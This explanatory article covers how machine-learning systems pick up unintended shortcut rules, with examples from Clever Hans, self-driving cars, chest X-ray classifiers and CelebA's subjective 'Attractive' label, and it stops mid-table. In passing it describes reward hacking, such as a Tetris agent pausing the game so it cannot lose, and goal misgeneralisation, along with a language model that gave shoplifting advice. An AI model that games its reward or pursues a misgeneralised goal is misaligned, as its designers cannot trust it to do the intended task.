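# Spurious learned behaviours in AI systems: how rules nobody intended enter training, and how they are found and removed

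## The honking car and the kind of failure it illustrates

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer writes. Engineers collect many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs fit them. Usually more than one rule fits, and training can settle on one that nobody intended. A spurious learned behaviour is an action that a system takes because of such a rule and that no designer specified or wanted.

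A hypothetical self-driving car honks at some pedestrians and ignores others, though nobody is in danger. Its engineers wanted it to honk when a collision threatens, and they find no line in the program that tells it to do anything else. When they review the recordings, they notice that it honks mostly at people whom a passer-by would call attractive. No documented case of such a car has come to light, but self-driving cars do sound their own horns, with different honks for different situations (Waymo, 2016), and trained systems do acquire habits this odd. In 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that its own language models had acquired a habit of mentioning goblins.

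### With and without an "attractive" category

"It honks at attractive people" could describe two different machines. In one, the car's vision software has an output named "attractive", alongside outputs such as "adult" or "cyclist". Somebody included it, perhaps because a purchased set of face photographs came with that label. The component that controls the horn receives all of these outputs. Nobody programmed the horn component to use the "attractive" output, but it learned to during training because that output helped it fit the examples.

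The other machine has no such output. Its software turns camera images into thousands of unlabelled internal numbers, and some combination of them rises with light clothing, youth, sex or a certain way of standing. These properties correlate with people's judgements of attractiveness, so an observer who sorts the recordings finds the same pattern as before.

If an engineer suspects the named output, they can log its value at every honk, then force it to zero and see whether the honking stops. If no output is named, the engineer has to guess which visible property triggers the horn, then vary that property while keeping the rest of the scene fixed. The guess may well be wrong, because "attractive" was the observers' word. The car may respond to summer dresses, in which case it would also honk at a shop mannequin wearing one.

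Removal also differs between the two cases. Engineers can quickly disconnect a named output, but the same information may still reach the horn by another route. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions and that came to prefer men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges. Similarly, deleting the "attractive" output and retraining the car on the same recordings may only turn the easier case into the harder one.

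### What training does

A *training example* is one recorded case, for instance the camera images from a few seconds of driving. Its *label* is the answer that the system should give, here "honk" or "no honk". A *feature* is any property of the example that the system can compute and use: the distance to the nearest pedestrian, the brightness of the sky, the colour of a coat. The *loss* is a number that measures how far the system's output on one example lies from the label. In the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The *average training error* is the mean loss over all n examples:

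average training error = (1/n) × [loss(output₁, label₁) + … + loss(outputₙ, labelₙ)]

Training changes the system's internal numbers step by step so that this average falls. The formula includes only outputs and labels, not the reasons behind an output.

Suppose the car's engineers have 1,000 recorded scenes. In 100 of them the driver honked, each time because somebody stepped into the road, and all 100 come from a beach road in July. The other 900, in which the driver didn't honk, come from a city in winter. "Honk when a collision threatens" and "honk at people in summer clothes" then both fit every example, so both have zero training error. The link between summer clothes and honking is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in these recordings but doesn't follow from the task of avoiding collisions. A decision rule that relies on it is a *shortcut*.

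The two rules produce different behaviour once the car meets scenes unlike those in the recordings, a change called *distribution shift*. In November, a man in an overcoat steps off the kerb and the car, following the shortcut, doesn't honk. The next July, it honks at people eating ice cream on the pavement, and someone watching might reasonably conclude that it honks at good-looking people.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the general case in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Let θ be all the internal numbers that training can adjust. Trouble can arise when two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both perform well on the training data but behave differently on later data. Which one training produces depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance, including the random values training starts from.

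In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network, a program made of layers of simple adjustable units, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. The network sorted new pictures with the same layout very well. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its performance fell to the level of random guessing, so it had been using position. A convolutional network, another common design, could not have taken this shortcut, because its construction prevents it from relying on location.

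The usual way of checking a trained system would have missed the problem. Developers commonly split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so the spurious correlation appears in both. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on test data from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically. Their example is a classifier that recognises cows on grassland but misses a cow on a beach.

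### Clever Hans and the tanks

The idea comes from animal psychology. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read and name musical notes, mostly by tapping out answers with a hoof. His owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him for free, and in September 1904 a commission of 13 people concluded that there were no tricks. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described the experiments that then explained how Hans did it.

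Pfungst held up cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present could see the card. Pfungst then put large blinders on Hans, who answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made without noticing as the taps reached the right number. Von Osten had wanted to teach him arithmetic, and thought the horse took in unspoken questions by hearing them.

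If a test only partly removes the feature a system is suspected of using, the system can pass even though it depends on that feature. In these trials, the first blinders von Osten supplied were too small. In 39 of the 108 trials with them, Pfungst could not decide whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans answered correctly in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which Hans saw nothing, so Hans seemed to need no visual cue.

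Machine learning researchers use the name "Clever Hans" for models that give right answers by way of unintended cues, a usage that the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates with its own definition of a shortcut. In the best-known case, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined an image classifier that identified horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. The pictures had been collected automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), horse pictures very often had such a watermark. The classifier's high accuracy did not reveal its reliance on the tag, just as Hans's correct answers did not reveal his reliance on head movements, a parallel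 that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws. Pfungst found the mechanism by changing the conditions, and more correct answers alone could not have revealed it.

Lecturers and textbooks have long told a similar story, in which the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did perfectly on pictures that the researchers had held back from training, then failed on new ones. In the story, somebody noticed that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather rather than detect tanks.

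This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story, found no original report behind any of them. Citations tend to lead back to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI research, which already calls the story a legend. The versions also disagree on nearly every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, the date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War, and in some versions the sunny photos are the ones with tanks.

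The story probably began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, he recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested at the talk that the network was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones, but he mentioned no test that proved him right. The essay links the talk to a real project at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. Researchers there were already working on ways to remove overall brightness from their photographs, so they are unlikely to have made the alleged mistake. The link is a conjecture, and nobody can settle the question completely because the Army classified the project's final reports.

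The essay also argues that the legend exaggerates the danger. It cites a 2011 comparison of image collections by Torralba and Efros, in which a classifier trained to recognise cars in one collection fell from 57% to 36% accuracy on another, a heavy loss but well short of the total collapse in the tank story. The objection is fair, but it only concerns overall accuracy, and a car that drives well but honks at the wrong people would lose very little of that.

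### Bugs, bad rules, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Other faults can produce the same honking. A programmer might enter a warning distance of 30, meaning feet, in a program that counts in metres. The car would then honk at people more than three times as far away as intended. This is a *programming bug*: the code departs from what its author meant. A *hand-written rule* can also do exactly what its author meant but fail in a situation the author didn't foresee. For example, "honk at anyone near the lane who moves towards it" will make the car honk at passengers boarding a bus. In both cases somebody can find and correct the line responsible, which isn't possible with a learned rule because it isn't written in a line of code.

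In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more frequent. *Reward hacking* is learning to score well in a way the designers did not want. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that was supposed to learn to play the video game Tetris but learned to pause it instead, since a paused game cannot be lost. A car rewarded for every pedestrian who stays on the pavement might likewise learn to honk at all of them. The fault lies in the reward, which encourages something other than what the designers had in mind.

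In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is correct, but the system competently pursues a wrong goal that happened to agree with the right one throughout training. Shah and colleagues describe a simulated agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order, often alongside a second program that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and kept receiving penalties, although following had never itself been rewarded. In this work, saying that a system has a "goal" means only that its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, and doesn't imply that the system represents or desires anything. But the competence is essential. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, and they do not count that as goal misgeneralisation.

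They also repeated an experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues with the game CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end and typically ignored the coin. Making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score, which suggests that the agent only hit it by accident on the way.

These categories overlap because "shortcut" describes the rule that the system learned, while "reward hacking" and "goal misgeneralisation" identify where the fault lay. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, treat loopholes in a reward as shortcuts. Shah and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations in image classification can count as goal misgeneralisation, such as when a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies relies on the snow in the picture.

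The kind of failure the honking car illustrates depends on its recordings of human drivers. If the drivers honked at attractive strangers, the labels contain that habit and the car reproduced it faithfully, so the specification was wrong. If they honked only at danger, and danger happened to coincide with summer clothes, the labels were right and the failure is goal misgeneralisation.

Watching the finished car will not show which it was. Shah and colleagues had the same difficulty with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model may have seen mostly innocent questions in training and learned to give informative answers even to harmful ones. But the people who rated its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have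 preferred the shoplifting advice. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues did not settle on an explanation.

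## Why training adopts a rule nobody wrote

In the recordings from the beach road and the winter city, "honk at people in summer clothes" fitted the data exactly as well as "honk when a collision threatens", so chance could decide between them. In other data, the unwanted rule fits better than the intended one, so training that only lowers the average error will tend towards the unwanted rule.

### A worked example with two cues

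Suppose the engineers collect 2,000 new scenes, all correctly labelled, half "honk" and half "no honk". The car can compute two cues. The first is a hazard cue, which estimates whether a pedestrian's path will cross the car's. It matches the right answer in 90% of the scenes, and it errs in the rest because people stop at the kerb or step out without warning. The second is whether the pedestrian wears summer clothing. This matches the right answer in 95% of the scenes, because most of the honking scenes come from a beach. The cues are independent given the answer, which means that among scenes with the same right answer, an error in one cue doesn't make an error in the other more or less likely.

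The rule with the fewest errors weights each cue by its log-odds, the logarithm of how often it is right divided by how often it is wrong:

hazard cue: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20

clothing cue: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94

The rule adds a cue's weight when the cue points to "honk" and subtracts it when the cue points to "no honk". The car honks if the total is above zero. When the cues disagree, the clothing cue always decides the result because its weight is larger, so the hazard cue never changes a decision. An engineer who looked inside the car might find an excellent hazard estimate even though the horn depends only on clothing.

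Counting scenes gives the same result. The cues disagree in 280 of the 2,000 scenes, with clothing right in 190 of these and the hazard cue right in 90. Both cues are wrong in another 10 scenes, so a car that follows clothing makes 100 errors (5%) and a car that follows the hazard cue makes 200 (10%).

Now the car is used in a town where clothing is unrelated to danger. Clothing matches the right answer half the time, so the clothing rule's error rises to 50%, while the hazard rule's stays at 10%. If clothing matches in a share q of the scenes met in use, the clothing rule's error is 1 − q, so the hazard rule is better whenever q is below 90%. The same threshold applies in training. If clothing had matched in 89% of the recordings, the hazard cue would have had the larger weight and clothing would never have determined the answer. Experiments with tool-using agents have also found a correlation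 threshold.

### How a 5% error hides a 100% error

A *group* consists of the examples that share both a right answer and a value of the spurious feature. The car's recordings contain four:

| Right answer and clothing | Scenes | Errors of the clothing rule | Errors of the hazard rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honk, summer clothes | 950 | 0 (0%) | 95 (10%) |
| Honk, other clothes | 50 | 50 (100%) | 5 (10%) |
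| No honk, summer clothes | 50 | 50 (100%) | 5 (10%) |
| No honk, other clothes | 950 | 0 (0%) | 95 (10%) |

Statisticians call the expected loss of a rule its *risk*. With the simple 0-or-1 loss, risk is just the error rate, and there are three versions of it:

group risk = errors in the group / scenes in the group

average risk = sum over all groups of (the group's share of scenes × its group risk)

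worst-group risk = the largest group risk

For the clothing rule, the average risk is 0.95 × 0% + 0.05 × 100% = 5%, and the worst-group risk is 100%. For the hazard rule, both are 10%. The man in the overcoat who steps off the kerb belongs to the second group, and the people eating ice cream on the pavement belong to the third. The clothing rule gets all of them wrong, but its average risk stays low because they make up only 5% of the data. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) therefore judges models by their worst-group risk, and some methods for removing shortcuts train directly on that measure.

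A held-out test set from the same recordings has the same mix of groups, so it again gives about 5% for the clothing rule and 10% for the hazard rule. An engineer who chooses the car with the better score will therefore choose the wrong one. Collecting a million more scenes at the same beach and in the same city would only make the two figures more precise.

Recent experiments show the same gap in language models. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, in the ordinary way, to minimise average error. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, the answer was usually "yes" for pairs with many words in common, so counting shared words was a shortcut that often worked. BERT scored 84.9% on held-out pairs from the same source, but 62.4%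 on a test set where the shortcut fails. On a second task, judging whether two questions ask the same thing, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.8%, which is worse than random guessing.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, trained classifiers on smaller and smaller random samples of bird photographs. In the full set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, the same match rate as the car's clothing cue. Average accuracy stayed high even for very small samples, but accuracy in the worst-performing group dropped substantially.

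*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures how closely a model's output follows the label when only the irrelevant part of the input, such as the background behind a boat, carries information about the label. The paper proves a trade-off between this quantity and the error on new data from the training source, so relying on the background can lower that error. The car's clothing cue also lowers its test error, which would double without the cue.

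### Networks prefer features that are easy to compute

Training adopts the clothing rule above because it makes fewer errors. Neural networks can also adopt a shortcut that makes no fewer errors than the intended rule, if the shortcut's feature is easier to compute. Researchers call this tendency *simplicity bias*.

The best-known demonstration is in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Harshay Shah et al., 2020). The researchers joined pairs of small pictures, one above the other. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a car, and the other paired a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either picture alone was nearly enough to solve the task, and a network that saw only the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy. Four standard image networks trained on the full pairs all reached 100%, but they used only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles at random among the pictures left the networks' outputs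 essentially unchanged, while shuffling the digits made the outputs unrelated to the right answer.

In a second experiment, the simple feature was also the less reliable one. The researchers defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in a boundary between the two classes. They built artificial data in which one feature needed only a single straight cut but could classify at most 95% of examples correctly, while several others needed boundaries with many pieces but could classify every example correctly. The networks relied on the simple feature alone and had about 5% error. After the researchers deleted that feature from the data, the same networks learned the complicated ones and made no errors.

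The car could therefore learn to sound its horn based on clothing even if the hazard cue were more reliable. Colour can be read from a few pixels of one image, whereas estimating where somebody is walking requires comparing several images.

It is less certain how far this extends to ordinary data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues used only artificial or partly artificial data and offered the wider claim as a conjecture. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes this reliance on artificial data to the lack of a general definition of a "feature". It supplies a definition and establishes the bias under it, but only for networks with a single hidden layer, which are much simpler than those in use. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that the bias can also harm a group whose examples are harder for the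 model than everyone else's, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

Some newer work attributes more of the problem to the data. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites Rafferty and Rajan's comparison of network designs across four large collections of chest X-rays. They found no design that was consistently robust to a change of source, and concluded that the properties of the datasets drive failures more than the design does. This doesn't refute simplicity bias, because if all the usual designs share that bias, comparing them will not reveal it.

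### Large models can memorise the exceptions

Neither cue is right in all of the car's 2,000 training scenes, but a large enough network can still reach zero training error by memorising the scenes its rule gets wrong. It could follow clothing and memorise 100 exceptions, or follow the hazard cue and memorise 200. If training favours solutions that require less memorising, the network will learn to follow clothing. The 100 memorised scenes won't help in a new town, where none of them recurs.

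Sagawa and colleagues proposed this explanation after training networks to tell blond people from everyone else in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with hair colour and other attributes. Few of the blond people were men, so a network could use sex as a shortcut. The researchers tried to prevent this by giving each group the same total weight in the training objective. This worked fairly well with the smallest network, which had an error of 25.6% in the worst group. As they widened the network, its average error on new pictures fell and its training error went to zero, but the worst-group error rose above 60%. In simulated data, the harm from larger models disappeared when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size.

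When Sagawa and colleagues trained without the equal weighting, worst-group error was high at every model size. In their experiments, plain average-error training was enough to produce the shortcut in small and large models alike, and increasing the size made equal weighting stop working as a remedy. These results don't prove that bigger models take more shortcuts, although people sometimes cite them as proof.

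The results of Korakakis and colleagues are also evidence against a simple rule about size. On the shifted version of the question task, the basic BERT scored 33.8%, a larger BERT 42.9%, and T5-3B, a model with about three billion adjustable numbers, 51.2%. These models also differ in design and earlier training, so the improvement may have several causes. Even the best score was barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

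### Equally accurate models can behave differently

With the 90% and 95% cues, repeating the training would give the same result each time, because one rule has the lower error. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a *structural* failure, meaning that the best possible score on the training source requires the spurious feature. They were more interested in cases like the earlier recordings, where both rules fit every scene. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source.

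To see how much this matters, they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

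Researchers trained 100 versions of BERT on the same data to rate how similar two sentences are. For many occupations, they compared each version's rating for a pair such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating when "woman" was replaced by "man". A version that ignores sex would show no difference on average. The versions performed the rating task about equally well, but some had picked up stereotypes about women's occupations far more strongly than others. The correlation between their rating differences and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

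The effect also appeared in medical models, although the evidence there is thinner. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from their training data than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-disease model differed in accuracy on one of the darker skin types by more than sampling noise would easily explain. D'Amour and colleagues describe this finding as exploratory.

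This seems to conflict with simplicity bias, which should push every copy towards the same feature. In the digit-and-vehicle experiment, all the networks did use the same feature, the digit. The two results are compatible if copies use the same feature when one is much simpler than the rest, and use different ones when several are about equally simple. Neither study tested that explanation.

Later work broadly supports D'Amour and colleagues. Dharmasiri and colleagues used many methods to select 10% of their training pictures and found that models with similar average accuracy could differ drastically in accuracy on the worst-performing group, so the choice of training examples can matter, as the random seed does. The medical review *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology* accepts "underspecification" as a correct term but considers shortcut learning the more mechanistic explanation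 of why models fail at new hospitals. Underspecification explains why the outcome of training is uncertain, and a shortcut is one possible outcome.

### Pneumonia and the hospital in the picture

In chest X-rays, the hospital an image came from can play the same role as the beach in the worked example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A model could score well on a mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH images only by identifying where each one came from.

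A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), gives one likely reason. Radiographers place small metal tokens in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, and these often looked different between hospitals.

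The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also scored lower on each hospital's images separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, with 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, gave 0.861 on the combined images.

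These comparisons do not prove that the model used the hospital as a shortcut, because the sites differed in other ways. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than the NIH's. Human curators labelled the Indiana images, while software derived the labels at the other two sites from written reports. Indiana also contributed only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the model's score there could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.745 and 0.885.

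In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two large sources and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When 5% of patients at each source had pneumonia, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from its own sources. When one source had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the model scored higher on new images from its own sources but not on images from Indiana. The researchers still caution that they could not fully assess what else contributed to the differences between hospitals.

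Later studies have found many other cues of this kind. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* describes models for diagnosing lung disease during the COVID-19 pandemic that relied on the typeface of a hospital's annotations, or on whether the patient was lying down. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that a general-purpose model, asked to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, relied heavily on a concept the researchers labelled "wiring". This concept covers the pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads that doctors attach to people they already believe to be ill.

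Researchers also continue to test models at hospitals that supplied no training data. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), for example, tests two classifiers trained on the NIH images on radiographs from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. An external test can expose a drop in accuracy but does not identify the feature responsible, and a model can pass if the same shortcut works at the new hospital. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, a COVID-19 study, acknowledges that it ran no targeted checks, such as covering up the markers.

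Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked inside a network to study how it responded to the text hospitals stamp on X-rays. An *attention head* is a component that determines which parts of an image the network draws on at a given step. One of the network's 144 heads concentrated on the top-left corner, where the text is stamped, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When the researchers erased the text and filled the gap with realistic tissue texture, the head's attention to the lungs increased by about half in those 123 images and hardly changed in the others. After further training on X-rays, the head still concentrated on the corner in 121 of the 123.

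It is unclear whether any diagnosis depends on that head. Disabling it in a network trained for diagnosis changed 5% of the predictions, and no more often for the affected images than for the rest. Disabling two more heads with it changed 10%, again with no difference between the two groups. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the text information in many places, so removing a few leaves the shortcut intact. The results are equally consistent with a network that registers the text but doesn't use it. The head also showed its preference in a network trained only on ordinary photographs, so it can't have learned it from a link between hospitals and disease. The study supports only the conclusion that the text is available to the network and that further training didn't stop the network from attending to it.

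### When the "spurious" feature really does predict

Many of these features carry real information, so calling them all spurious is open to objection. X-rays from Mount Sinai were labelled as showing pneumonia nearly 30 times as often as those from the NIH, and a sensible doctor would take that into account. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The surgeons may have known things that the photographs don't show, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink.

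Automatically discarding strong predictors can remove useful ones. *Fairness is Not Flat* (Rodriguez-Alvarez, 2026), a short preprint, flags any feature whose weight in a simple model is more than twice the average. On census data, this method classifies capital gains as a shortcut for predicting income. But people with large capital gains do tend to be rich, and the size of a weight doesn't show whether a predictor is good or misleading.

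The objection is right about the training data, but whether the feature remains useful depends on where people use the model. Ink marks are missing if people use the classifier before the patient sees a surgeon. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a drain in an X-ray is excellent evidence of the condition. But the patients who most need the classifier have not been treated yet, so they have no drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* recounts an earlier finding that a classifier for collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one.

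Nobody can tell from the training data alone which rule the designers intended. Suppose a beach resort buys the same 2,000 scenes to train a promotional car that greets holidaymakers with its horn. The resort intends the rule "honk at people in summer clothes", so it regards the 100 scenes that contradict the rule as labelling mistakes. The engineers who want to prevent collisions regard those 100 scenes as the most informative in the collection. Yet anything either team can compute from the recordings, including the training error, the held-out error and the weights of the two cues, is the same for both.

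Worst-group error has the same problem, because somebody has to choose the groups. If the engineers group the scenes by right answer and clothing, the clothing rule has a worst-group error of 100% and the hazard rule 10%. If they group the same scenes by right answer and hazard cue, the clothing rule has the lower worst-group error, at 5%, while the hazard rule's is 100% because it is wrong in every scene where its cue misleads. To choose the first grouping, the engineers must already know that clothing shouldn't matter. They can only learn that from outside the recordings, for instance from a decision about what the horn is for, or from an experiment in which the same person steps into the road in a swimsuit and then in an overcoat.

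## Labels that record an opinion: how "attractive" becomes a category

One version of the honking car had an output named "attractive", a label that came with a purchased set of face photographs. Before the set was sold, someone had to decide which faces to give that label. An engineer can check a "honk" label against whether the pedestrian stepped into the road, but "attractive" is a *subjective label*, which records an annotator's opinion and can't be checked against any independent fact.

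The best-known collection of such photographs is CelebA, in which the networks of Sagawa and colleagues used sex as a shortcut for predicting hair colour. It holds 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities, each labelled yes or no for 40 attributes, from "Eyeglasses" and "Wearing Hat" to "Big Nose" and "Attractive". *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, calls the last two highly subjective and lists 16 studies of fairness in machine learning that use CelebA.

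### Who labelled the celebrities

CelebA's creators wrote only that "a professional labeling company" had annotated the images. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, found no description of the method or estimate of how consistent the answers were. According to a slightly fuller account quoted in *Fairness GAN* (2018), the annotators were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited from mainland China over three months. Neither account gives the question the annotators answered, the number of people who saw each picture, or what happened when they disagreed.

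The collection contains about 8.1 million answers. If each came from one person, the 50 labellers gave about 160,000 answers each, or one every 12 seconds through three months of eight-hour days. If three people had answered every question, they would have had about four seconds per answer. So many of the "Attractive" labels are quite possibly the quick judgement of one person in their twenties.

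### How often two people disagree

Wu and colleagues asked two annotators to label 1,000 random CelebA images without seeing each other's answers. The annotators disagreed about eyeglasses in only 3 images, all of people who had pushed their glasses up onto their heads. They disagreed about "Attractive" in 377, compared with the roughly 500 disagreements expected if both had labelled by coin toss.

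People can disagree often about a label even when it isn't subjective. The same two people disagreed even more often about "High Cheekbones" (512 images) and "Oval Face" (466), but these labels describe the shape of a face, so a precise definition and measurements could settle most cases. For 12 attributes on which people rarely differ, Wu and colleagues had two annotators agree on the correct answers and compared these with CelebA's. About 43% of the sampled images that CelebA labels "Bald" did not show a bald person. No comparable error rate exists for "Attractive" because nobody has correct answers to check the labels against.

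CelebA also contains many duplicate photographs. Among 5,068 pairs of duplicates, 482, or roughly one in ten, had conflicting "Attractive" labels. The company's labels were therefore more consistent than the two annotators' answers, perhaps because the same worker often labelled both copies, or because the workers shared unpublished instructions. Consistency within one workforce doesn't show that other people would agree with the labels.

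Some of the disagreement arises because the label must be yes or no. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained a classifier on CelebA and examined the distribution of its scores. Few faces scored near the line between yes and no for eyeglasses, but many did for "Attractive", so a small change in score moved many faces across the line.

### How a vote turns a minority taste into ground truth

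When several annotators judge a picture, a majority vote is the obvious way to merge their answers. Suppose the car's engineers order their labels from a town of 1,000 adults. Of the 300 in their twenties, 210 (70%) find bleached hair attractive, compared with 140 (20%) of the 700 older adults. In the whole town, 350 people (35%) find it attractive.

The labelling company hires only people in their twenties. It shows each photograph to three of them, chosen at random, and records the majority answer. To keep the example simple, assume that they judge by hair alone. For a photograph of somebody with bleached hair:

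chance that all three say yes: 0.7³ = 0.343

chance that exactly two say yes: 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441

chance of the label "attractive": 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

About 78% of these photographs receive the label, although 65% of the town would disagree with it. If the company had drawn its annotators from the whole town, the figure would be 28%. Hiring more people in their twenties would make things worse, because with 25 votes per photograph, 98% would receive the label.

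The vote also discards disagreement. In 56% of the photographs labelled "attractive", one of the three annotators had said no, but the file records the same "yes" as for a unanimous vote.

A classifier then learns from the file. If hair is also the only feature it can use, it makes the fewest errors by always answering "attractive", which is wrong in 22% of cases rather than 78%. In the town, 35% of people share this taste, but 78% of the labels and 100% of the classifier's answers reflect it. Researchers call the labels they test against *ground truth*, and a test on more photographs from the same company would measure the classifier's accuracy as 78%.

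### What the classifier learns to predict

CelebA's "Attractive" label is hard for simple systems to learn. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) reports that a small network using small images scored about 51%, no better than guessing, while a larger one already trained on a million other images reached 76%. CelebA's creators reported 78% to 81%.

The two annotators in the consistency study agreed on only 62% of images, whereas a good classifier correctly predicts the company's labels for 80%. The comparison is rough, because the people and the pictures differ, but it suggests that the classifier has learned the habits of a particular workforce.

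The problem remains when a machine replaces the annotators. In *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, Lu and Zhong (2024) had LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about pictures, label 1,000 CelebA images. This cost less than 1% as much as human annotation, and they conclude that such models could replace people for some tasks, especially where the labels are objective. The model matched the original label on 970 images for "Eyeglasses" but on only 591 for "Attractive". When two reviewers relabelled the 409 disputed images, they agreed with the original label in 298 cases and with the model in 111. Their taste was evidently closer to that of the original annotators, which doesn't mean the model was wrong.

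### An audit of the "Attractive" label

CelebA's annotators labelled a much larger share of women than men attractive. *Through a fair looking-glass* (Rajabi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2022) reports that 67.9% of women and 27.9% of men had the label in a training set of 182,599 of the images. The annotators also judged from the photographs who was a woman and who was a man.

Park and He (2026), in *Beyond Performance Disparities*, examined what lay behind those totals in three stages. They first measured how often the other 39 attributes occur together and sorted them into seven bundles. They assigned each image to the bundle whose attributes it matched most fully, then compared the sexes within each bundle. Their regression gives these shares of images labelled attractive:

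| Main attributes in the bundle | Women | Men |
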